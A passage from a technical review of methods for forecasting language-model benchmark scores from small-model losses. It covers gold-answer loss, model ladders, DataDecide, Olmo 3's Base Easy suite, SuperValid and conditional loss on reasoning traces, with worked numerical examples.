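If all the available models score at chance, the direct formula doesn't help. On a four-option test, an accuracy of 26.5% gives a Q of 0.02 and a −ln Q of 3.9, while 25.75% gives 0.01 and 4.6. At 25% or below, the logarithm is undefined. These accuracies are only 0.75 percentage points apart, and on a test the size of ARC-Challenge, luck alone moves a guessing model's score by more than that.

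Krajewski and colleagues therefore generally fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. They also trained models on C4 alone, with up to 6 × 10^21 operations. The formula fitted well on eight tasks, but the models scored at chance on the maths and code tests, which left no usable trend to fit.

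van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested a similar situation with Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 operations. On GSM8K, the models stayed close to zero until about 10^22 operations. The largest model solved 25.9% of the problems. An ordinary S-shaped curve, fitted to the accuracies of models with at most 10^20 operations, gave a forecast 13 points too low. Including models with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points. A curve fitted to just the three smallest models gave a forecast that was too high, so even the direction of the error depended on which models went into the fit.

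Van Adrichem and colleagues made better forecasts by giving the models hints. One method puts a worked solution in the prompt with some of its words hidden, another shows only the beginning of the solution, and a third lets a stronger model influence the choice of each token. With half the words visible, all but the smallest Delphi models scored above 7% on GSM8K. The researchers then fitted a single curve relating accuracy to compute and the amount of help, and used it to predict accuracy without help.

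Models trained with at most 10^20 operations, when helped by a stronger model that had seen the solutions, were enough to forecast the largest model's accuracy to within 3 points. Across five combinations of model family and benchmark, hints from worked solutions reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. This is strong evidence that models with near-zero scores have measurable abilities. However, the forecasts were for larger models in the same family, so they do not show that hints can identify the better of two training corpora.

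### Mixed causes and repeated data

A survey of trends can't show why a task is irregular. Of the 46 tasks, 15 have fewer than 300 questions, and two have only 32. The accuracy of a model that guesses on 32 four-option questions has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, so results on such a task could look trendless even if loss were a perfect guide to ability. The testing software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some experiments also had incorrect answers marked as correct for SIQA, a test of social reasoning.

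Poor tuning may be another cause. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues write that forecasts of task performance have the same tuning problems as loss forecasts and add to them. Gadre and colleagues tuned their small models at 20 tokens per parameter and used the same settings from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter.

The surveys also contain less independent evidence than one might expect from the number of models. Gadre and colleagues' forecasts and the 39% result come from the same training runs, so an oddity in those runs could affect both. The 200 DataDecide checkpoints come from only 25 combinations of size and corpus, and checkpoints from the same run share a random seed. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects may share biases. They also limit their conclusion to current practice, since better methods of measuring and fitting might make more tasks predictable.

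Finally, the percentage depends on which tasks are in the collection. HellaSwag and MMLU each appear twice among the 46, with different numbers of examples in the prompt, and one arithmetic test appears with and without spaces. Krajewski and colleagues' 12 benchmarks include only six of the tasks in that collection, so their success is hard to compare with the 39%. None of the 46 tasks requires a long worked solution or a working program, so developers can infer little from the 39% about how well loss predicts performance on such tests.

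## Loss on correct answers and task-related text

General-corpus loss can mislead because it averages over text that has little to do with the task. An alternative is to measure loss on the task's own text. The simplest way is to give the model a benchmark question followed by the correct answer and record the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Even a model that never picks the correct answer assigns it some probability, so loss on the correct answer can separate models that all score near chance.

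### The loss on the gold answer

For a question x and a gold answer y with T tokens and B bytes, the loss in bits per byte is

answer loss = −(1/B) × Σ log2 p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

The sum runs over the T tokens of the answer. The question affects the probabilities of these tokens, but its tokens are not included in the sum. The loss for a benchmark is the average loss over its questions.

When asked what the Earth's core is mostly made of, one model gives the correct answer, "iron", a probability of 0.20. Its loss on that answer is −log2 0.20 = 2.32 bits, or 0.58 bits per byte, since "iron" has four bytes. A second model gives "iron" a probability of 0.10, so its loss is 3.32 ÷ 4 = 0.83 bits per byte. If both models give "magma" a probability of 0.30, both get the question wrong, but the first model's lower loss on "iron" shows that it is closer to getting it right.

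Dividing by bytes stops long answers from dominating the average and, as with general text, makes models with different tokenizers comparable.

### Forecasts from a ladder of small models

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this loss for two-step prediction in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They measured answer loss and forecast performance separately for each task, whereas Gadre and colleagues had converted loss on C4 into an average error over many tasks.

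The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The "ladder" was a set of 16 small models with the same design and data mixture. The team trained four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 operations, just under 1% of the compute for the two targets together.

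The first step fits the Chinchilla formula to the answer losses of the 16 finished models. For MMLU the result was

L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

The second step fits an S-shaped curve from answer loss to accuracy, with full-answer scoring:

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

The second curve gives an accuracy of 26% at a very high loss, which is about chance level, and approaches 100% at a low loss. Every checkpoint has both a loss and an accuracy, so the team could fit this curve to about 1,400 points. They smoothed the points and dropped the first tenth of each run. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to keep the curve sensible on tasks where the small models do badly.

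For the 7-billion-parameter target, the first formula gives a loss of about 0.75 (0.21 + 0.09 + 0.45), and the second converts this to an accuracy of about 51.5%. The paper rounds its constants, and the team's own forecast was closer, within 0.6 points of the true score of about 49%. The loss forecast has to be accurate because an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by 0.8 points near this point on the MMLU curve, and by 2.3 points at the middle of the steeper HellaSwag curve.

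The table gives the errors for all eight tasks in percentage points. It also includes forecasts that use loss on C4 instead of the answer loss.

| Task | 7B, answer loss | 7B, C4 loss | 13B, answer loss | 13B, C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
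| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

Forecasts from answer loss were within about 2 points on the first four tasks. Their errors on the two ARC tests were so large that C4 loss did better on average, although C4 loss was worse on six of the eight tasks for the 13-billion-parameter model. Bhagia and colleagues still prefer answer loss. They give most weight to MMLU and HellaSwag, which have over 10,000 questions each, and they expect C4 loss to work poorly for some other kinds of task. The ladder and target models all learned from the same data, so the good results for C4 loss are consistent with the controlled experiments, but the test doesn't show which loss is better for choosing between corpora.

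The forecasts went wrong at different steps on different tasks. On ARC-Easy, the first step, which forecasts loss, overestimated the 7-billion-parameter model's loss by 13.3%. On OpenBookQA, the forecast loss was only 1.3% off, but the curve that converts loss to accuracy was 8.2% off. On CommonsenseQA, the forecast loss was 11.7% off, but this caused an accuracy error of only 4.2% because that task's curve is shallow.

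Bhagia's team looked for a way to anticipate such failures. They measured how much the answer loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder run. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step. Most of that correlation comes from WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns, which had by far the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Without WinoGrande, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about 0.33, so fluctuation is a weak predictor of error on the other tasks.

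Ladders trained with less compute made less accurate predictions. When the ladder used 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter target's compute instead of 3.2%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer. The team also used the full ladder to predict the performance of a 32-billion-parameter model, with 0.45% of that model's compute. The predictions were within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

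Merging the two steps into one formula with seven constants raised the average error to more than 30 points. Krajewski and colleagues had more success with a direct formula, perhaps because theirs has only two constants per benchmark and they fitted it to more runs.

The ladder can't forecast accuracy when models answer with option letters, because its own models are too small to have learned that format. To forecast MMLU accuracy in that format, the team had to fit the second curve to checkpoints of the target models, from as late as halfway through training for the smaller one. The forecasts were then within 0.4 points of the actual accuracy, but a developer who must complete half the target run before making a forecast saves little compute.

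### Choosing between 25 corpora

A forecast accurate to within 2 points may still be too rough to choose between two corpora whose scores differ by 1 point. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied such choices directly in *DataDecide*. They trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. The corpora include well-known web collections, versions of these with stricter quality filters or without code, and mixtures of two collections. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, and the project took about 820,000 GPU-hours.

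The billion-parameter models serve as targets. To calculate decision accuracy, the team counted a corpus as the better of two if its targets had the higher mean accuracy over three seeds. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and guessing would get about 150 right. Ranking the corpora by the average accuracy of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests got about 80% right, or 240 pairs. Each of these smaller models takes about 2% of a target's compute. The measure counts every pair equally, so some of the 60 mistakes were probably between corpora whose targets differed little in accuracy. For some corpora, the targets' accuracy on most tasks varied by up to 2 points between seeds, so the better of two similar corpora is hard to identify even at full size.

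The compute needed to rank corpora well varied greatly between tasks. Very small models could rank them on ARC-Easy, but HellaSwag required much larger ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints from the target runs ranked corpora better than guessing.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight kinds of scaling law, fitting each separately to every corpus. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of a single size. The default version, a two-step method, forecast accuracy at a billion parameters with a respectable average error of 3.1 points, but it did not improve the ranking. In principle, a scaling law should do better when one corpus is better for small models and another for large ones. The curves often crossed in these experiments, but it was hard to tell real crossings from noise.

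### Wrong options

The main objection to answer loss is that it ignores the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options, and further training raises the probability of the correct one from 0.20 to 0.30 and that of the strongest wrong one from 0.25 to 0.35, while the other two stay at 0.05. The loss on the correct answer falls, but the model still gives a wrong option the highest probability.

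| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the gold answer, in nats | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| Total probability of the four options | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Correct option's share of that total | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Correct option minus strongest wrong option | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Accuracy on the question | 0 | 0 |

The answer loss falls by a quarter, but the model still picks the same wrong option. This can easily happen in training, because a model that learns what answers to geology questions look like will give more probability to both "iron" and "magma". Bhagia and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, for the general argument that accuracy depends on how probability is divided among the right and wrong options. Anyone forecasting accuracy therefore has to forecast the probability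 of the wrong options as well as the right one.

A natural response is to include the wrong options in the loss. Bhagia's team tested a version that compares the loss on the correct option, L_correct, with the losses L_k on all the options:

option loss = L_correct + ln Σ e^(−L_k)

If the L_k are whole-answer losses in nats, this is the negative logarithm of the correct option's share of the options' total probability. The change in the example does not help accuracy, and it lowers this measure only from 1.01 to 0.92, a smaller drop than in the answer loss.

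When the team used the target models' true losses, option loss predicted accuracy better than answer loss did, with an average relative error of 2.75% against 3.6%. In the first step, forecasting the loss from small models, the two had about the same average error. But option loss varies over a narrow range, so a tiny error in the forecast loss leads to a large error in the predicted accuracy. On PIQA, where each question has two options, a model that guesses has an option loss of 0.69, and a model with an option loss of 0.65 gets 83% of the questions right. The complete forecasts from option loss were better than those from answer loss on ARC-Easy, CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and OpenBookQA, but they missed by 9 to 10 points on MMLU and by 6 to 9 on HellaSwag.

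When small models were used to rank corpora, ignoring the wrong options did little harm. Magnusson and colleagues compared accuracy with four continuous measures: the probability of the correct option, the total probability of all the options, the correct option's share of that total, and its margin over the strongest wrong option. They adjusted each for the length of the answers in characters. At most small sizes, the probability of the correct option and the total probability gave decisions at least as good as any other measure, and on five of the ten tasks they were clearly better. The target models were still ranked by accuracy, which is what developers want to predict.

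The total works surprisingly well, given that it rises just as much when a model assigns more probability to a wrong answer. Magnusson's team suggest that it indicates how much text about the subject the model was trained on. Even a wrong option in a biology test is usually a biological term, and a corpus that makes such terms more predictable probably contains more biology. When models are too weak to tell the options apart, exposure to the subject may be the most useful measurable difference between models.

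This advantage disappears with larger proxy models. When the proxies used more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy and the measures that penalise wrong options tended to give better decisions. On the tasks where the probability of the correct option had been ahead, its decision accuracy did not improve with scale and sometimes fell. So the objection that answer loss ignores wrong options matters most for larger proxies and for numerical forecasts of accuracy. Developers with very small models have more reason to use loss on the correct answer alone.

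The same experiments included four tasks that require models to write the answer, among them the coding tests HumanEval and MBPP. On these two, small models' accuracy was almost useless for ranking corpora, but the probability they gave to the reference solution predicted which corpus would give the target model higher accuracy for about 80% of pairs. With probability as the measure, MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the two coding tests were all more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly what it takes to train a 10-million-parameter model.

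On two maths benchmarks, the probability of the reference solution at small scale correctly ranked over 80% of pairs by the same probability at a billion parameters, but it hardly predicted how many problems the larger models solved. The high decision accuracies that Heineman and colleagues found for loss on GSM8K and MATH probably have the same limit. Models with a billion parameters solve so few of these problems that their ranking by accuracy is mostly noise, which no proxy measure can predict, and this may partly explain the poor predictions. Later researchers used the same models to test losses on reasoning traces.

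### Olmo 3's Base Easy suite

The Allen Institute for AI has since made answer loss a routine tool. *Olmo 3* describes two sets of benchmarks for base models. Developers use Base Main, which reports ordinary scores, for large models. For models with fewer than about a billion parameters, they use Base Easy, which measures loss in bits per byte on the gold or human-written answers available for Base Main tasks. Base Easy includes code and maths, and one of its tests measures loss on solutions to the MBPP problems in 17 programming languages.

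To check that Base Easy gives a usable signal, the developers ran Base Easy and Base Main on 25 small models from the OLMo 2 scaling experiments and 70 public models, spanning 10^18 to 10^25 operations of training compute. In each group of tasks, Base Easy losses were already changing at the scale of the small data experiments, while Base Main scores still had room to improve at the highest compute.

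They also studied noise, using the last 50 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model and ten outside models trained with similar compute. As a result, they replaced samples of 1,000 questions with the full set where one was available. They dropped BoolQ because models tended to alternate between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. They kept CruxEval, a test of predicting a program's output, but removed it from the code average because its noise could hide changes in the other code tests.

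The developers' most demanding use of Base Easy was to choose the proportions of the pretraining data. They trained many models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, giving every model a different mixture. They used about five models per data source, so choosing among 24 web topics would take about 120 models. For each task, they then fitted a regression that predicts answer loss from the proportions of the mixture. Finally, they searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss, while limiting how often text from any one source could repeat.

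A 30-million-parameter model would almost certainly be at chance on most of Base Main, so something like answer loss is the only practical way to compare mixtures at this size. The checks on Base Easy show that the losses improve with scale, but not that they pick the right mixture for a large model. For evidence of that, the developers rely on earlier work such as DataDecide. Its target models used about 1,300 times as much compute as one of these 30-million-parameter models, while the smaller Olmo 3 model used about 460,000 times as much. The chosen mixture beat the natural proportions of the data in the developers' evaluations, but this doesn't show how close it was to the best available mixture.

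### Too few tokens and unfamiliar phrasing

Answer loss can also be noisy because many gold answers are only a few tokens long. OpenBookQA's test set has 500 questions, so if the answers average three tokens, it contains 1,500 answer tokens. Suppose the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 nats. The standard error of the average is then about 2 ÷ √1,500, or 0.05 nats, even if the tokens are independent. Under the same assumptions, a million tokens of general text would reduce it to 0.002 nats. Comparing two models on the same answers removes part of this error, but the ranking can still be misleading on a small benchmark.

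Loss on benchmark answers also depends on how the answers are phrased. Ordinary text rarely consists of the word "Question", a sentence, the word "Answer" and an isolated noun phrase. A model trained on many quiz pages learns this format, so its loss on the answers can fall without any gain in knowledge. A model trained on good textbooks may have more knowledge and still have a higher loss, because it assigns more probability to full-sentence answers than to the benchmark's one-word answers. Measuring loss in bits per byte corrects for the length of an answer but not for its style.

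### Writing new validation text

One way around both problems is to write longer text about the knowledge that a benchmark requires. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, did this with 16 benchmarks, which they grouped into six domains such as general knowledge, code generation and reasoning. Their method has four stages:

1. A language model reads a benchmark question and its answer, and lists up to six concepts that someone would need to know.
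2. A search system looks for passages about each concept in FineWeb, a large web corpus.
3. A second language model discards passages that are not closely related to the concept.
4. The first model uses the remaining passages to write new text, which explains the concepts, adds related facts and ends with practice questions, answers and explanations.

In the paper's example, the benchmark question is which disorder an obese person with breathing problems during sleep is likely to have. The concepts include breathing-related sleep disorders and obstructive sleep apnea. The search finds a passage about sleep apnea and depression, and the final text explains what blocks the airway, lists typical symptoms and includes new questions about who gets the condition. The whole collection has 86,102 such texts. A model's loss on a domain is its average loss per token on all of that domain's text, so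 it covers the explanations and new questions as well as the answers.

Sun and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve from this loss to the average benchmark score in each domain. They used 14 public models, from Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters to very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They describe the correlation as strong and stable, but they report mean squared errors instead of correlation coefficients. The mean squared error averaged 0.00151 over all settings, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3.9 percentage points (√0.00151 ≈ 0.039).

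To test which stages matter, they left some out and repeated the fit for general knowledge. The full method had a typical error of 2.6 points. Using the retrieved web passages without rewriting them raised the error to 4.8, and using the benchmark questions with the correct answers filled in raised it to 8.5. The last result isn't evidence against the gold-answer loss, because the filled-in text seems to include the question's tokens, which that loss leaves out. A direct comparison with answer loss in bits per byte would have been more informative. In another test, text based on a whole domain of maths benchmarks predicted scores better than text based on a single benchmark, both within that domain and outside it.

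The team measured these errors on the same models they used to fit the curves. The models also differ so much in size and ability that many losses would show a clear trend across them. Two other experiments are closer to a developer's problem. In one, Sun's team trained three models with different designs and data mixtures, and found that SuperValid loss tracked their scores much more consistently than ordinary held-out loss did. In the other, they trained one model on 2 trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic data halfway through. The relation between general held-out loss and benchmark scores changed abruptly at the switch, while the relation for SuperValid loss stayed almost the same.

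The biggest risk is that the validation text fits the benchmarks too closely. Sun's team wanted to measure abilities without the quirks of particular tests, but they started from the same benchmarks whose scores they then predicted. The instructions for the last stage specify only multiple-choice questions, so much of the new text is formatted like a test. A developer who chose training data by this loss might favour synthetic lessons that end with quizzes, because they resemble the validation text. Scores on benchmarks not used to write the text are a better check of whether the loss measures anything broader. The test with maths text included scores from outside its domain, but it compared two versions of SuperValid text only with each other, not with ordinary held-out loss. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may inherit the benchmarks' biases. They also calculated loss per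 token with each model's own tokenizer, which makes comparisons between model families less reliable than bits per byte would.

The evidence that small models can stand in for large ones is also limited. The team trained a series of models with 10 to 324 million active parameters (the ones used for each token) on the same data, and their SuperValid loss fell smoothly with compute. The loss can therefore be extrapolated, but the team did not test whether different training corpora would rank in the same order for small models as for large ones.

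## Conditional loss on reasoning traces and labels

The correct answers in a benchmark are often too short to give a steady loss. SuperValid avoids this problem by using new text about the subject. Another approach keeps the benchmark question and lengthens the answer by having a strong model write out the steps that lead to it. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used the loss on such steps to predict benchmark scores. The work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. The MiniCPM team then turned this loss into ScalingBench and adopted it in place of corpus loss.

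### How the loss is calculated

The procedure has five steps:

1. The evaluator takes a question from a benchmark. If the question is multiple-choice, the input includes all the options.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the reasoning steps. For a multiple-choice question, these are an analysis of the problem.
3. The evaluator adds the label, which is the correct final answer.
4. The model under test reads the input, trace and label in one pass and gives a probability to every token.
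5. The evaluator counts the loss on the trace and label only.

Xiao and colleagues write this as −log P(answer | instruction), where the answer includes the reasoning. If x is the input and y is the trace followed by the label, with T tokens in total, the average per token is

conditional loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

This measure is the gold-answer loss computed on a much longer answer, one that includes a reasoning trace as well as the label. The traces are cheap to produce; Koh and colleagues, who use a related measure, put the one-time cost at under $10 per benchmark.

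Suppose the question is how many pens Tom has left if he has 3 boxes of 14 pens and gives 5 away. The trace is "3 × 14 = 42, 42 − 5 = 37" and the label is 37. The table gives invented probabilities for two checkpoints of a small model. Each number or sign counts as one token, and the comma is left out.

| Token | Probability, early | Loss, early | Probability, later | Loss, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
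| 3 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| × | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| = | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 42 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 42 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| − | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| = | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 37 | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 37 (label) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The average loss falls from about 1.3 to 0.5 nats. But suppose that after "3 × 14 =" the later checkpoint gives 52 a probability of 0.40 and 42 a probability of 0.30. If it writes its own solution by always choosing the most likely token, it will write 52, subtract 5 and answer 47. The early checkpoint also gets the question wrong, so accuracy stays at zero.

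The lower loss reflects real progress, since the model has learned that the solution requires multiplying and then subtracting. The chance of sampling this exact solution has risen from about 1 in 1.7 million to 1 in 240. A test with one attempt per question would almost never detect this improvement.

The label is only one of the 11 tokens here, and it would be less than 1% of a 150-token solution. Conditional loss is therefore almost entirely loss on the trace. Like general-corpus loss, it is an average, so a few decisive tokens can have little effect on it, which is why Koh and colleagues propose weighting the tokens.

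### Scoring with correct earlier steps

The evaluator computes each probability as if the model had written everything before it correctly. In the example, the model would have chosen 52, but the evaluator supplies 42 and then scores the subtraction. The model gives the label a probability of 0.80 largely because 37 appears just before it, so the model only has to copy it.

This resembles exposure bias, a known training problem described in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026). A model learns to predict each token from correct text, but in use it continues its own text, where small errors accumulate as the text gets longer. Conditional loss does not measure this accumulation.

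Conditional loss can also hide a failure at the start of a solution. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) reviews earlier research on tasks where the first decision requires planning and the rest follows easily. In these tasks, a model given the correct first tokens can predict the later ones without computing the plan.

In a hypothetical example, two models are scored on a 100-token solution in which one token decides the method. Model A gives that token a probability of 0.10 and every other token 0.98, while Model B gives it 0.60 and every other token 0.96. A looks slightly better on average loss, at 0.043 compared with 0.046 for B. But if the other tokens mostly affect wording, A will choose the right method in only 10% of attempts, compared with 60% for B.

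How often this reverses the ranking of real models has to be measured, but skill at single steps and skill at whole solutions probably improve together in most training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues' hints also supply part of a correct solution, and they improved forecasts of unaided accuracy. A reversal is most likely when two models are equally fluent but differ in how well they plan.

### Why the options are in the input

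Xiao and colleagues rejected two simpler measures for multiple-choice questions. They argue that loss on the text of the correct option can be inaccurate because it ignores the content of the wrong options, and that loss on the option letter is unstable because it depends on a single token. They therefore put all the options in the input and measure the loss on an analysis followed by the letter.

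When the model is shown the options, it can compare "iron" with "magma", and the trace can include the reason one of them is wrong. This partly answers the objection to gold-answer loss that a model may give more probability to right and wrong options at the same time. If the letters A to D already share nearly all the probability, the probability of B can rise much only if the total for the other letters falls.

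But the answer letter is one token in a long output, and the analysis before it has normally named the right answer, so a model can often predict the letter by matching that name to the list of options. Most of the loss measures the probability the model assigns to a correct analysis, and it doesn't penalize the model for assigning an incorrect one the same probability. The input includes the wrong options, but the loss doesn't directly measure how much more probability the model assigns to the right one.

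The argument about instability is easier to check. Take 500 questions and a standard deviation of 2 nats per token, as in the earlier estimate for OpenBookQA. With only the letter scored, the standard error of the average is 2 ÷ √500, or 0.09 nats. Traces of 100 tokens would reduce it to 0.009 if all tokens were independent. Tokens in the same trace share a topic and a difficulty, however. If ρ is the correlation between any two of them, then

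effective number of tokens = T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

With T = 100 and ρ = 0.05, a trace is equivalent to about 17 independent tokens, and the standard error is 0.02 nats, still only a quarter of what it is with the letter alone. This lower error is useful only if the loss also changes with the ability being measured, and many tokens in a trace have little to do with that ability.

### Errors and style in the traces

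GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes in its reasoning traces. If it writes "3 × 14 = 32, 32 − 5 = 27" and the evaluator adds the correct label, 37, the text contradicts itself. A model that multiplies correctly will have a high loss on 32, and one that follows the trace will have a high loss on 37. This will happen more often on harder benchmarks.

Koh and colleagues kept all the traces they collected, including those with incorrect answers, because removing the incorrect ones made little difference in preliminary experiments. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of GPT-4o didn't meaningfully change performance either. These results suggest that occasional errors in the traces do little harm to their measure. However, the measure omits the label, so a wrong trace can't conflict with a right answer.

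Checking the final answer also does not guarantee valid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that developers usually train modern reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which does not require the written steps to form a valid derivation. This could matter to anyone who replaces GPT-4o with a newer model. Koh and colleagues have not tested their method on the long traces such models write.

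A single trace also fixes one way of solving the problem and one way of writing it down. A small model might tend to add 14 three times, or to begin with a sentence about pens. It would then have a high loss on "3 × 14" even if it could reach 37. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), a study of small models that learn from larger ones, reports that the student is much less confident on the teacher's exact steps. The student also gives the tokens in its own flawed solutions a higher probability than the teacher does. Probability therefore depends partly on who wrote the text, so a better reasoner won't always have the lower loss.

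The style of GPT-4o is the main concern for a developer choosing between corpora, because a corpus with many machine-written solutions could lower the loss by teaching that style. Koh and colleagues found that ScalingBench's outputs also contain stock phrases such as "Final Answer:" and "I hope it is correct.", which rarely occur in pretraining text. If such a phrase takes up six tokens of a 120-token output, and a corpus that teaches it lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 1 nat, the average loss falls by 0.05 nats even though the model has learned no mathematics.

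Averaging the loss over several traces per question, written by different models in different styles, would reduce this dependence. A model that resembles the writers would still get a lower loss, but no single writer's habits would dominate the average.

### From model size to loss

Xiao and colleagues used the conditional loss for two-step prediction. For the first step they trained a ladder of six models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on the corpus of an existing model called MiniCPM-3-4B. They trained each size on 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 tokens per parameter. The longest run of the largest model used about 150,000 times as much compute as the shortest run of the smallest. They then fitted

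L = a/N^α + b/D^β

This is the Chinchilla formula applied to the conditional loss, but without the floor E.

Without a floor, the formula implies that enough parameters and data would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. That is implausible for a worked solution, because a writer can phrase it in many ways. Losses from models below a billion parameters may be too far above the floor for it to be visible, so the formula can fit them well. But if there is a floor, forecasts for large enough models will put the loss too low and the accuracy too high.

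### From loss to accuracy

The second step converts the loss into a benchmark score S with a sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve as in the logistic scaling laws:

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

The score starts at d, which should be close to chance level, and can rise to c + d. The midpoint is at l, and γ sets the steepness. If c is positive, γ has to be negative, because a positive γ would make the score rise with the loss.

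If a four-option test has d = 0.25, c = 0.70, l = 0.35 and γ = −20, a model would score 33% at a loss of 0.45, 60% at 0.35 and 87% at 0.25.

We cannot estimate this curve from the ladder models, because most of them score no better than guessing. The next table compares the curve above with a second one, which has c = 0.30, l = 0.25 and γ = −12.

| Conditional loss | Score on first curve | Score on second curve |
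|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.70 | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| 0.60 | 25.5% | 25.4% |
| 0.30 | 76.2% | 35.6% |

If every available model had a loss of 0.60 or more, no test of realistic size could distinguish the two curves, even though their predictions differ by 40 points at a loss of 0.30. Scores at chance level provide information about d but almost none about the other three constants.

Xiao and colleagues therefore fitted the curve to better-trained models from the MiniCPM-3 series and to checkpoints saved during its training. They used those with fewer than 4 billion parameters for the fit and held out two models with tens of billions of parameters to test it. They report that the curve predicted the larger models' scores well.

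A laboratory needs a set of capable models before it can translate small models' losses into scores, so one that has not yet trained a model family cannot do this. It can still rank training choices by conditional loss, which requires no sigmoid, provided that a lower loss goes with a higher score.

The models in the second step must also share a vocabulary with the ladder, because the loss is per token. Xiao and colleagues and the MiniCPM4 team therefore used only models with identical vocabularies. Dividing the total loss on the trace by its length in bytes would allow comparison across vocabularies, as it does for gold answers. Without that, the evidence comes from one group's own models, which may be more alike in data and training than models in general.

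The first use of the method was to estimate "capability density", the size a reference model would need to match a given model's score, divided by that model's actual size. For this, Xiao and colleagues ran both fits backwards. Solving the sigmoid for the loss gives

L = l − (1/γ) × ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

On the first example curve, a score of 75% corresponds to a loss of about 0.30. The formula from the first step then gives the number of parameters needed to reach this loss after training on 1 trillion tokens. The longest ladder run used about 50 billion tokens, so the estimate relies on that formula holding for 20 times as much text.

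The two larger test models do not check that extrapolation. Their scores were predicted from their measured losses, which tests only the second step.

### The evidence for ScalingBench

The MiniCPM team built ScalingBench from the validation sets of benchmarks. The original answers are usually only a few words long, so GPT-4o wrote most of the scored text. *MiniCPM4* supports the measure by plotting conditional loss against task scores for models the team had trained at various times. The fitted models have 0.36 to 4 billion parameters and differ in the sources and amount of their training data, but all follow the same sigmoid. Two models left out of the fit, with 7 and 80 billion parameters, also have scores close to the curve.

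The models were trained on varied data, which makes this plot more informative than one of models trained on a single corpus, where general-corpus loss already predicts task performance well. Extending the curve to the 80-billion-parameter model is also a large extrapolation, since that model is 20 times the size of the largest one in the fit.

Two test points are too few to reliably estimate the typical error of a curve with four constants, though they make a large error unlikely at those two losses. As in the SuperValid test, the models also differ so much in ability that many other loss measures would show a trend. The plot doesn't include general-corpus loss for the same models, so it can't show that ScalingBench is the better predictor. It also doesn't show whether ScalingBench can distinguish two models of the same size whose scores differ by a point or two.

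Contamination could also make the relation look better than it is. Benchmark questions and answers circulate on the web, and some end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models by letting them keep writing after they had answered a question. One, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test questions with their answers, and 96.3% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval with the reference code.

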